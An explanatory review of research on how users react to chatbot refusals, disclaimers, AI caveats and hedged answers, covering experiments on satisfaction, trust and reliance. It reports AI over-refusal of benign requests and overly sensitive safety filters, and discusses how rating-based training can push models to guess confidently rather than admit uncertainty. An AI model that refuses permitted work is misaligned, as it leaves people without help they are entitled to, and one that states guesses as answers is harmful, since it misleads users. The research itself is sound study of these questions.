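# How users react to chatbot refusals, disclaimers and hedged answers

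## What are refusals, disclaimers and hedges, and how are reactions to them measured?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever a user writes. Developers then train the models further, on examples and ratings of good replies, to make them useful and to keep them from helping with harmful things. Much of the caution that users notice comes from this later training. Most requests get a plain answer, but some get no answer, or one with a warning or an expression of doubt. People may react differently to the same response. For example, a warning about doubling a dose may stop one user from doing so, while another skips it as boilerplate.

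### Four kinds of reply

A refusal declines all or part of a request. A disclaimer is a statement added to an answer that limits its standing. An AI caveat points to the system's own nature as a limit, and a hedge expresses doubt about the answer. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Invented replies of each kind might read like this:

| Kind | Invented reply |
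|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about combining medicines." |
| Disclaimer | "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure tablets. This is not medical advice." |
| AI caveat | "As an AI, I can't examine you. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure tablets." |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think ibuprofen may raise blood pressure." |

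Disclaimers and hedges are easy to confuse. The hedge in the table weakens the claim about ibuprofen, while the disclaimer leaves the claim equally firm and changes only what the user may treat it as.

Real replies often mix these kinds. A chatbot might answer, "I'm not certain, but ibuprofen may weaken some blood pressure tablets. As an AI I can't see your records, so I can't suggest a dose. This is not medical advice." This reply contains a hedge, an AI caveat, a partial refusal and a disclaimer. An experiment comparing it with a plain answer could find a large difference in ratings without showing which of the four elements caused it.

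Refusals also vary in form. A direct refusal is short and gives neither a reason nor an alternative ("I can't help with that"). An explained refusal adds the reason. A redirection offers related help, such as a list of questions for the pharmacist. Partial compliance gives general information but leaves out the specific, usable detail. For example, the chatbot might explain how painkillers affect blood pressure without commenting on the user's own tablets.

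Researchers define "refusal" differently, which affects their counts. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, count a reply as a refusal even if it leaves only part of the query unanswered. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and put partial answers in a separate category. They classified 17% of the responses as full compliance, 4% as partial compliance and 77% as non-compliance; a safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. But their non-compliance category includes replies that withhold the requested text and give safer information on the same subject, which a user might well consider a partial answer.

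### Cannot and should not

Chatbots refuse for two broad reasons. In a knowledge refusal, the system lacks the information or ability to answer. In a policy refusal, the developer's rules forbid or limit the answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum et al., 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories, which one annotator applied to 8,600 real examples. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026), an essay that treats refusals as a form of censorship, condenses these categories. The "cannot" group covers missing tools, missing skills, requests that make no sense, and information that is too recent, absent from the training data or unknown to anyone. The "should not" group covers the developer's instructions, the law, dangerous information, privacy, and offensive or sexual material.

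OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, made a similar distinction. A model that could not fully follow an instruction was to say so explicitly and do the rest. For certain categories of harmful request, it was to refuse or give a limited, safe answer. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026.

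The distinction between knowledge and policy refusals matters for user reactions because they withhold different kinds of answer. A knowledge refusal may spare the user a hallucination, which is a fluent but false answer, while a policy refusal may withhold a correct answer that the developer did not want the system to give. A person could therefore resent policy refusals and still be grateful for knowledge refusals.

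However, users cannot always tell which kind of refusal they have received, because "I can't help with that" fits both. El Touny describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published material on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot cited blocked content as the reason and gave a fuller explanation only after further questions. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok produced summaries without any warning. This is one person's experience with one topic, but it shows how users may have to guess at the reason.

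Li and colleagues sorted the refusals they collected by the reason stated in the reply. Of these, 70% appealed to the harm or wrongness of the request, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's rules and 1% cited inability. Inability was rare because they had chosen prompts that were harmful. They separate appeals to rules from appeals to ethics because "my guidelines don't allow this" places responsibility on the developer, while "this would be wrong" places it on the person asking. Both are policy refusals in the sense used here, since both are based on the developer's rules. Their inability category also includes claims to lack a body, emotions or personhood, so an AI caveat can be the stated reason for a refusal.

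A refusal can also be a mistake. Anthropic calls it over-refusal when a model declines a benign request, such as a chemistry teacher's question about storing bleach. To measure this, someone has to decide which requests are benign. Dai and colleagues chose requests that could fairly safely be counted as benign, asking models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models and changed over time without announcement. For example, refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025.

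### What users meet today

OpenAI moved away from single-sentence, apologetic refusals with GPT-5 in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why. Earlier training had taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. This worked poorly for dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The researchers gave o3, an older OpenAI model, two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a compound used in fireworks. It fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but gave a one-line refusal to the one that began "Tell me how".

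Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. During training, each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed but dangerous answer has *s* = 0, so its reward is zero. A flat refusal is safe, so *s* = 1, but its *h* is close to zero and so is its reward. A reply that explains the limit and offers safe, relevant help might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, so it gets a higher reward than either. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. Given the engineering version of the fireworks prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures and explained why, then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

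Yuan and colleagues report that this method produces large gains in helpfulness, especially on malicious prompts. In a controlled comparison, the helpfulness score of safe replies to those prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. An automated grader assigned the scores and was instructed to give hard refusals a 1, so part of the gain follows from how the scale was defined. The researchers separately tested whether human reviewers agreed.

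OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates. These figures come from the developers' own tests, though outside researchers Dai and colleagues also found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a technique that keeps the decision to refuse but shifts the reply towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

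Chatbots still restrict some harmless requests, particularly about computer security and biology, where separate filters monitor the conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them outright. Interconnects' commentary *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a company statement that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but still found the filters quite sensitive. Anthropic accepted that the filters for the later Fable 5.1 would still block some benign uses, though with fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

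The wording of refusals has also changed. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals; by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Across all 16 models, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else and 39% supplied a substantive alternative. Medical disclaimers have also become rarer.

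An experiment that uses "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" tests a reply that current chatbots seldom give. Its comparisons may still hold. If people preferred a refusal with an explanation to one without, there is no obvious reason for that preference to have reversed. The level of annoyance it recorded is a poorer guide to how users react now. Older test replies may also lack the moral disapproval that Li and colleagues found in many refusals. Their study had no human participants, so it did not measure how users feel about that disapproval.

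### How researchers study reactions

The cheapest method is the rated vignette, in which participants read a short exchange between a chatbot and an imaginary user and score the reply. Researchers can change one phrase at a time and recruit hundreds of people, so vignettes are good at isolating the effect of wording. Their weakness is that participants didn't want anything from the chatbot themselves, so they lose nothing when it refuses.

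A simulated chat partly solves this problem. The participant types a request, or works through an assigned task, and receives a reply that the researchers wrote beforehand. Being refused in the middle of a task is closer to the real experience, and the researchers keep control of the text. But the researchers still choose the task, and a participant who will be paid either way has little reason to mind a refusal.

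Studies of live use follow people as they use a working chatbot, ideally for their own purposes. Researchers can see from the logs whether a user rephrases a refused request, gives up or comes back the next day. But refused requests differ from answered ones in topic and in who sends them. If refused users return less often, something other than the refusal may be the cause, unless researchers assigned refusals at random.

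In a vote between two replies, a person sees both and picks the better one. Yuan and colleagues used this design with 2,000 real prompts on illicit behaviour, showing three to five human reviewers two anonymised replies to each prompt in random order. Reviewers found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%, with ties in about 12%. In the controlled pair, where only the safety training differed, the split was 53% to 30%. This is decent evidence that informed readers prefer the newer style. However, the reviewers were chosen for their strong record on professional tasks, and they were judging replies to strangers' prompts. Their votes don't measure how it feels to be refused, or whether the person who wrote the prompt would have liked either reply.

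In interviews, participants can describe reactions that scores leave out, such as feeling hurt by a refusal or thinking that a disclaimer seemed written for lawyers rather than for them. Interviewers usually speak to a few dozen people at most, and often to people who have a notable experience to report, so interviews can reveal a kind of reaction but not how common it is.

### What they measure

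Studies that seem to disagree have often measured different things. Frustration is a feeling at the moment of the reply. Satisfaction is a judgement of how well the reply or the whole conversation served the user. Trust is a belief that the system is dependable, and researchers mostly measure it by asking users directly. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on or agreeing with what the system says. In a common test of reliance, participants answer a question and then see the chatbot's answer, and researchers record whether they switch. Willingness to return is whether a user would use the system again, and a log of visits is stronger evidence of it than a stated intention to come back.

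A user's feelings, stated trust and behavior don't always match. The user with the blood pressure tablets may be frustrated by a refusal and yet trust the chatbot more for knowing its limits. Another may call the chatbot untrustworthy in a survey but still take the ibuprofen on its advice. More reliance isn't always better either, since a hedge is useful when it makes people less likely to agree with a wrong answer.

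Researchers record most of the attitudes on a rating scale, such as one from 1 ("not at all frustrated") to 7 ("extremely frustrated"). These ratings can be averaged, but the step from 2 to 3 may not reflect the same change in frustration as the step from 6 to 7, and two people who feel equally frustrated may choose different numbers.

In a between-subjects comparison, each participant sees one kind of reply, and the researchers compare the groups. Participants can't guess the study's purpose by noticing the contrast between replies, but the study needs random assignment and fairly large groups to even out differences between the people in them. In a within-subjects comparison, every participant sees every kind of reply, so researchers can compare each person's reactions with that same person's reactions to the other kinds. However, earlier replies can affect reactions to later ones.

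A regression is a formula that predicts an outcome from several features. Each coefficient is the predicted change in the outcome when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. If the outcome is a satisfaction score and the coefficient for "refusal" is −1.5, the formula predicts a score 1.5 points lower for a refusal than for an answer. Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, which can be true even of a small effect.

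A moderator is a feature of the person or situation that changes the size or direction of an effect. Let *R* be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and let *E* be 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice:

satisfaction = *a* + *bR* + *cE* + *d*(*R* × *E*)

The refusal changes a novice's satisfaction by *b* and an expert's by *b* + *d*. If *b* = −1.5 and *d* = 1, novices lose 1.5 points and experts lose 0.5. Expertise is then a moderator, and *d* measures how much it changes the refusal's effect. If *d* is zero, experts and novices react alike on average, though individuals within each group may still differ widely for unrecorded reasons.

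An average effect alone doesn't show how much people differ. Suppose 100 users would all rate a plain answer 5 out of 7. If they all rate a refusal 4, the average effect is −1. If 50 rate it 2 and the other 50 rate it 6, the average effect is still −1, but half the users prefer the refusal. A between-subjects study can't measure these differences directly because each person reacts to only one of the replies. A within-subjects study can, but a single pair of ratings also reflects mood, inattention and the particular example. To separate lasting differences from that noise, researchers need repeated ratings from each person and a statistical model that estimates how much individual effects vary.

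## Do users prefer a wrong answer to a refusal?

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people rated false answers as more satisfying than knowledge refusals, even though a refusal can spare users a hallucination. But the participants were unsure whether those answers were false, so the result doesn't show that people prefer answers they know are wrong.

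### The experiment

Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Almost three quarters used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant went through 18 questions and clicked a button to reveal each reply, which appeared as if a chatbot were typing it. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies months earlier.

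The questions came from TruthfulQA, a standard set of test questions for language models. They included what happens if you swallow gum, whether tap water is safe to drink and whether American lawyers can lie for their clients. The researchers prepared a true answer, a false answer and a refusal for each question, and each participant saw only one of the three. The models made the false answers by changing important details of the true ones while keeping the answers believable. For example, the true answer about lawyers was that strict ethical rules forbid lying, and the false one was that lawyers may exaggerate details if this helps the case. The true and false answers were all two short sentences long, so participants could not tell them apart by length.

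All the refusals were knowledge refusals, and each began by saying that the chatbot was unable to answer the question. Participants in one group received no refusals, those in two groups received two, and those in the other two groups received four. Within each pair of groups, one saw only the refusal and the other also saw a reason, either that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

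After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. If the reply was an answer, they also rated its accuracy from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). At the end they rated the whole system on 13 items, including how competent and trustworthy it seemed and whether they intended to use it again. The researchers averaged these items into one overall score. The experiment compared kinds of reply within each participant and frequencies of refusal between participants.

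### Satisfaction with single replies

The table gives the average ratings in each group. The overall scores are estimates for a participant with an average need for cognitive closure.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals | System overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.35 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
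| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

Every group that received refusals was most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. True and false answers together scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals on average. False answers alone scored 1.08 to 1.79 points higher, and the gap was smallest where refusals were rare and came with a reason.

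When the chatbot rarely refused, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused often, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two gains was significant, which is decent evidence that reasons help more when refusals are rare. Still, the data are compatible with a gain of up to about 0.4 points for frequent refusals, so a reason may have helped a little there too.

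It isn't clear why the benefit shrank. People who got four refusals read each of the two reasons twice, so the reasons may have started to look like boilerplate. Or perhaps a chatbot that can't answer four everyday questions seems incompetent whatever reason it gives. Both refusal rates, 11% (two of 18 replies) and 22% (four of 18), were also well above those that Dai and colleagues measured for harmless requests.

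Refusals without a reason scored so low that repetition could hardly lower their scores further. On a scale that starts at 1, an average of 1.23 means at least three quarters of the ratings were the lowest possible. The similar scores for two and four such refusals therefore don't show that people are indifferent to repetition. The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores, because participants rated how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer. Someone who thought the chatbot was right to decline could still reasonably have chosen 1.

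### Did participants know that the answers were false?

Nahar and colleagues write that participants preferred hallucinations to refusals despite recognising them as less accurate. Participants did rate the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, with average ratings of 3.05 to 3.16 compared with 3.86 to 3.98. But the ratings for false answers were still just above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that, on average, participants doubted these answers without knowing they were false.

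An average near 3 could also come from a mixture of people who were fooled and people who were sure the answer was wrong. A single rating of 3 might mean "partly right" or "I have no idea", because the accuracy question had no option for people who couldn't judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when unsure people have to give a rating, it may not reflect a real preference, and recommends adding an "unsure" option.

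The experiment is therefore better evidence that people prefer an answer that might be right to no answer. That preference is sensible when little depends on the answer. If an answer about swallowing gum has a fair chance of being true, you may learn something from it, and a mistake will probably do you no harm. People who use chatbots for news seem to have a similar preference. Nick Hagar, a researcher quoted in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), says they know the answers are imperfect but keep asking.

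Among answers, satisfaction followed perceived accuracy, and true answers scored about 0.8 points higher than false ones on both measures. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) similarly reports a strong correlation between users' satisfaction with a search assistant's answers and their confidence that the answers were accurate. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment may have valued accuracy highly and still given refusals the lowest score, because a refusal contained no information that could be accurate.

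Participants in the experiment were probably more suspicious than ordinary users, because half of the answers were false and the instructions presented the study as a test of how well people judge accuracy. Ordinary users might be even more satisfied with false answers, at least until they discovered the error. The topic may also matter. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants' trust in inaccurate advice was about two points lower than their trust in accurate advice.

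Learning that a chatbot's answer is wrong can sharply reduce people's trust in it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated their trust in chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before and after learning whether the answers were correct. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when an answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Nahar and colleagues' participants learned only at the end of the study that some answers had been false, so their ratings don't reflect this drop.

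*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) comes closer to comparing a refusal with an answer that people know is wrong. In this survey, 268 users of assistants such as Alexa and Siri imagined 12 kinds of failure and rated their confidence in the assistant from 0 to 100 after each. In one kind, the assistant failed to understand and replied with something like "Sorry, I don't know that". In another, it gave information that the description clearly showed to be wrong. For example, it said a restaurant was open until 1 am, but the user drove there and found it had closed at 11:30 pm.

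Participants had almost the same confidence in the assistant's ability after both failures, at 45 for not understanding and 44 for wrong information. On integrity, meaning confidence that the assistant would not harm its user, wrong information scored lowest of all 12 failures. So the false answer had no advantage once people knew it was false. This is weaker evidence than a live test, because participants only imagined the failures. The assistant's "I don't know" also came from misunderstanding a command, which may annoy people more than a gap in its knowledge.

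### Rating a reply and rating a system

Participants disliked individual refusals but didn't give clearly lower ratings to systems that refused. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher overall than the average of the four that did, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). This interval rules out a large drop in ratings from refusing, but not a small one. Giving reasons for refusing also made no significant difference to the overall score.

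Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals, a barely significant difference. The two groups' ratings were almost identical for true answers and for false ones, so most of the drop came from the low scores for the two refusals. The same calculation gives an average of about 2.9 for the group with four unexplained refusals, nearly half a point below the group without refusals, but its overall score for the system was only about 0.14 points lower.

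People evidently don't judge a system by averaging their satisfaction with its replies. One reason may be that the overall score included qualities such as friendliness, which a polite refusal doesn't necessarily reduce. Each participant also used only one system, so they had nothing to compare it with. Users who can get an answer to the same question from a rival chatbot might judge the refusing one more harshly.

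Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusing some questions makes a chatbot's other answers seem more believable, as sometimes saying "I don't know" may do for a person. They found no such effect, as all five groups gave similar ratings of accuracy and similar estimates of how confident the AI was in its answers. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgment.

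However, the refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false, the same share as without refusals. Participants who trusted the refusing system's answers more would have been mistaken. A fairer test would use a chatbot that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. It could, for example, replace four of its nine false answers with refusals and keep all nine true ones. Users might then notice that its answers were more reliable, particularly if they could check some of them.

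### Need for cognitive closure

People differed in a way that the average overall scores don't show. Before the questions began, participants completed a six-item measure of need for cognitive closure, which is how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. One item was "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Nahar and colleagues then estimated the reactions of high and low scorers, meaning people one standard deviation above and below the average on this measure.

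High scorers rated the never-refusing system 0.41 points higher than the refusing systems. Low scorers rated it 0.24 points lower, although this difference was not significant. These opposite tendencies help explain why refusals had so little effect on the average rating.

Ratings of refusing systems hardly varied with need for closure, falling from about 3.30 among low scorers to 3.23 among high scorers, while ratings of the never-refusing system rose from 3.06 to 3.64. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from high scorers liking the system that always answered, although Nahar and colleagues describe it as high scorers judging refusing systems more negatively. Only 121 participants used the never-refusing system, so the pattern needs confirming in a larger group.

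People who scored high on wanting definite answers didn't dislike single refusals any more than low scorers did. They rated their satisfaction 1.93 points lower for refusals than for answers, compared with 1.96 points for low scorers. The researchers had expected a larger gap among high scorers. The very low ratings for refusals may partly explain the result, because someone who especially hates refusals can't rate them below 1.

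High scorers, who most favoured a system that always answers, were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 for low scorers. Nahar and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't make chatbots guess more to please these users, and suggest giving them fuller explanations or a clearer next step instead.

Some evidence suggests that explaining refusals would help. In a questionnaire at the end, people with a high need for closure viewed AI refusals less negatively, by about half a point, if the refusals they had seen came with reasons. People with a low need for closure showed no clear difference. Those with a high need for closure also viewed refusals more negatively after seeing four than after seeing two. But the researchers treated this questionnaire as exploratory, and in the ratings of individual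 refusals, the benefit of a reason did not clearly depend on need for closure.

The questionnaire also included the statement "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all." Responses averaged 3.03, in the middle of the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.40, which is about the spread there would be if equal numbers of people had chosen each option. Participants were thus divided on whether any answer was better than none, even though almost all of them gave bare refusals the lowest mark. A single item can't show how stable these opinions are, but the division is a reason not to read the average satisfaction ratings as a preference that everyone shares.

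### Effects on users' own decisions

Satisfaction ratings also don't measure how a wrong answer affects the person who believes it. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) measured opinions and decisions. They asked 108 people to label short phrases as describing a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from software. Most of the phrases were clear, and the software always labelled those correctly. For the ten ambiguous phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", one group saw correct suggestions, another saw wrong ones, and a third saw none because the software abstained.

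The three groups rated the software's performance, competence and trustworthiness similarly. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trustworthiness was 5.78 when the software was right, 5.72 when it abstained and 5.88 when it was wrong. This agrees with Nahar and colleagues' finding that refusing does little harm to a system's overall reputation. But Papenmeier and colleagues had told the abstention group in advance that the software would sometimes reach no decision, which may have made the abstentions easier to accept.

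Participants labeled the ambiguous phrases correctly 76% of the time when they saw correct suggestions, 69% when they saw none and 42% when they saw wrong ones. About half of those who saw suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a guess has to be before it helps. Suppose the software always makes a suggestion on ambiguous phrases and is right with probability *p*. If people respond to its right and wrong suggestions as these groups did, their expected accuracy is

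76*p* + 42(1 − *p*) = 42 + 34*p*

A suggested answer improves on the 69% that people achieved without one only if the suggestion is right more than about 79% of the time. If it were right 75% of the time, people would do slightly worse than with no suggestion, though they would probably think just as well of the software. The threshold would differ for other tasks, especially those people know little about.

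Withholding bad advice can help professionals too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see inaccurate AI predictions or to have them withheld. Withholding the predictions made the clinicians' treatment decisions more accurate, but it also led them to miss more conditions that were present.

A wrong answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which participants could consult an AI that gave wrong advice. Without the AI, they answered correctly 27% of the time and admitted ignorance 44% of the time. With it, those figures fell to 9% and 3%. Offering money for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%.

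### What happens if developers train on satisfaction

Nahar and colleagues use their results to warn developers about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's ratings of replies. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply wrongly names State College, and the other says the system isn't confident enough to answer. If people rate the wrong answer higher because it is at least concrete, training will teach the model to guess.

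The satisfaction ratings show how strong this incentive could be. Take the group that liked refusals best, the one with two explained refusals. If a guess is right with probability *p*, its expected rating is

3.77*p* + 2.99(1 − *p*)

Users rate a refusal 1.91 and a guess that is certain to be wrong 2.99, so guessing always rates higher than refusing, however likely the guess is to be wrong. Training a model only on these ratings would always favor guessing over refusing.

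The incentive to guess would change if raters knew which answers were false. If, for illustration, they gave every known falsehood a 1, the expected rating of a guess would be 3.77*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of being right. This exceeds the 1.91 for a refusal only when *p* is above about 0.33, so below that the model would do better to refuse. Part of the problem is therefore that people are asked to rate answers they can't check.

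Tests that score only accuracy also reward unwarranted guesses, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Simply telling a model that errors are costly may not be enough to undo such training. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers gave 11 leading models of the time questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them that each wrong answer would cost λ points. With one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, answering is worthwhile only if

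*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when λ is 1, and more than 99% sure when λ is 100. The models still almost never abstained when the researchers raised λ from 1 to 100.

The evidence that human preferences push models away from refusing is mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which learn from human choices how to score replies during training. Every model tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. That result concerns hedges rather than refusals, but it is consistent with Nahar and colleagues' argument. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, found that refusals did little to distinguish the replies people chose from those they rejected. That analysis covered refusals across a whole set of preference data, so it doesn't show what people chose when the alternative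 to a refusal was a false answer.

Nahar and colleagues didn't train a model on their ratings, so their warning is still a prediction. Developers can also correct for the bias. *One Bias After Another* adjusted reward models to favour expressions of doubt when the models would have ranked the answers wrongly, and direct answers when they would have ranked them correctly.

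## How much does the wording of a refusal matter?

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants were more satisfied with knowledge refusals that gave a reason, at least when refusals were rare. Experiments that include policy refusals also find that people react better to a reason or an alternative than to a bare "I can't help with that". But people still rate a well-worded refusal far below an answer. They mind partial compliance least, which differs from other refusals in both its wording and how much information it gives.

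### Bare refusals, reasons and alternatives

Wester, Schrills and colleagues ran two early studies on this question in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024). One covered requests that the model lacked the technical ability to fulfil, and the other covered requests restricted by social policies. In both, they compared a brief refusal without a reason (the baseline) with three longer styles: factual, diverting and opinionated.

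Participants found the baseline refusal, which was short and gave no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which is roughly redirection. The baseline's low ratings don't show whether people minded the missing reason or just the curtness.

### Five replies to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted direct refusal, explained refusal and redirection from that experiment. They added partial compliance and compared all four with full compliance (a complete answer).

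The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific. Each participant used four mock chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous or sensitive topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, participants chose two topics from a list of five and saw one question on each. They were told to imagine having a benign motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other.

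The questions were neutral. One, for example, asked for classic jokes. Under the benign motive, the participant was a humorist collecting jokes for a coffee-table book, while under the malicious one, the participant wanted jokes that could be reworked to offend particular groups. GPT-4o had written five replies to each question beforehand, one of each type, without seeing either motive.

Half of the participants received full answers to their benign questions and refusals to their malicious ones. The other half received the reverse. Everyone therefore rated four full answers and four refusals, one of each kind. Together they gave 3,840 sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

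A regression gives the predicted frustration for each type of reply:

frustration = 2.30 + 1.11*P* + 2.27*R* + 2.31*E* + 2.85*D*

Here *P*, *R*, *E* and *D* stand for partial compliance, redirection, explained refusal and direct refusal. Each is 1 if the participant received that reply and 0 otherwise. For a full answer they are all 0, which leaves a frustration rating of 2.30. For a direct refusal only *D* is 1, so the prediction is 2.30 + 2.85 = 5.15. The same calculation gives these predictions for other ratings:

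| Reply | Frustration | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 2.30 | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 5.34 | 4.28 |
| Redirection | 4.57 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.25 | 3.24 |
| Explained refusal | 4.61 | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.51 | 3.30 |
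| Direct refusal | 5.15 | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 3.60 | 2.51 |

A direct refusal did worst on every measure. Adding a reason lowered frustration by 0.54 points, about a fifth of the gap between a direct refusal and a full answer. It helped most with perceived transparency, which rose by 1.53 points, more than half the gap on that measure. This makes sense, since a reason tells people why they aren't getting an answer but doesn't give them one.

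The comparison between direct and explained refusals is this experiment's closest test of wording alone, because neither reply gives the user what they asked for. But the reasons given may have been unusually weak. One of the questions was "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which is hard to give a convincing reason for refusing to answer. Good reasons for refusing more doubtful requests might help more.

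Redirection did no better than explanation on frustration or satisfaction. It scored slightly higher on helpfulness but clearly lower on transparency. This is less encouraging than Wester and colleagues' finding that people appreciated the diverting style, though redirection still beat a direct refusal in both experiments. Its value presumably depends on how close the alternative is to what the user wanted. Zheng and colleagues' chatbot declined to give specifics and offered information on a related, safer topic, which may be of little use to someone with a simple question about jokes.

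Users disliked partial compliance far less than any other type of refusal. Zheng and colleagues report that it reduces negative perceptions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. That figure refers to the difference in frustration between a refusal and a full answer, which shrank from 2.85 points to 1.11. Frustration itself fell by about a third, from 5.15 to 3.41. Some of this improvement must come from the general information that partial compliance provides. The replies also differed in length, because GPT-4o was instructed to write concise direct refusals and comprehensive full answers.

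These are all average reactions. Each person saw each kind of refusal only once, on a different topic each time, so the experiment can't distinguish a dislike of redirections in general from a dislike of one particular reply. Zheng and colleagues also recorded little about the participants beyond their age and English proficiency, so the experiment can't show what sort of person minds a blunt refusal most.

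### Did the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive had a negligible effect on reactions. They compared motive with three ratings by participants: how far the chatbot should have complied, how far it did comply, and how well the reply fitted their expectations about what information it should share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on satisfaction was 0.73 for fit with expectations and 0.00 for motive. The effect of motive reached 0.02 on helpfulness and was close to zero on everything else.

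How well a reply fit participants' expectations was the strongest predictor of every reaction, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants rated both the fit and their reactions to the same reply in the same questionnaire. People who were annoyed by a reply would probably also say it wasn't what they expected, so the close relationship may partly reflect a general like or dislike of the reply.

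Including these ratings in the regression could also hide the effect of motive. One question asked participants to consider the motive when rating whether the chatbot should have complied. If imagining a malicious motive made someone think the chatbot should refuse, and therefore mind a refusal less, the regression would attribute much of that change to the rating rather than to motive.

A second regression lets the effect of each reply depend on the motive. It also includes a term for whether the reply matched the motive, meaning a full answer to a benign question or a refusal of a malicious one. The reply type and motive already determine whether they match, so this term is redundant, and many different sets of coefficients would fit the ratings equally well. The individual coefficients are therefore hard to interpret, but all of these sets give the same totals, which can be compared.

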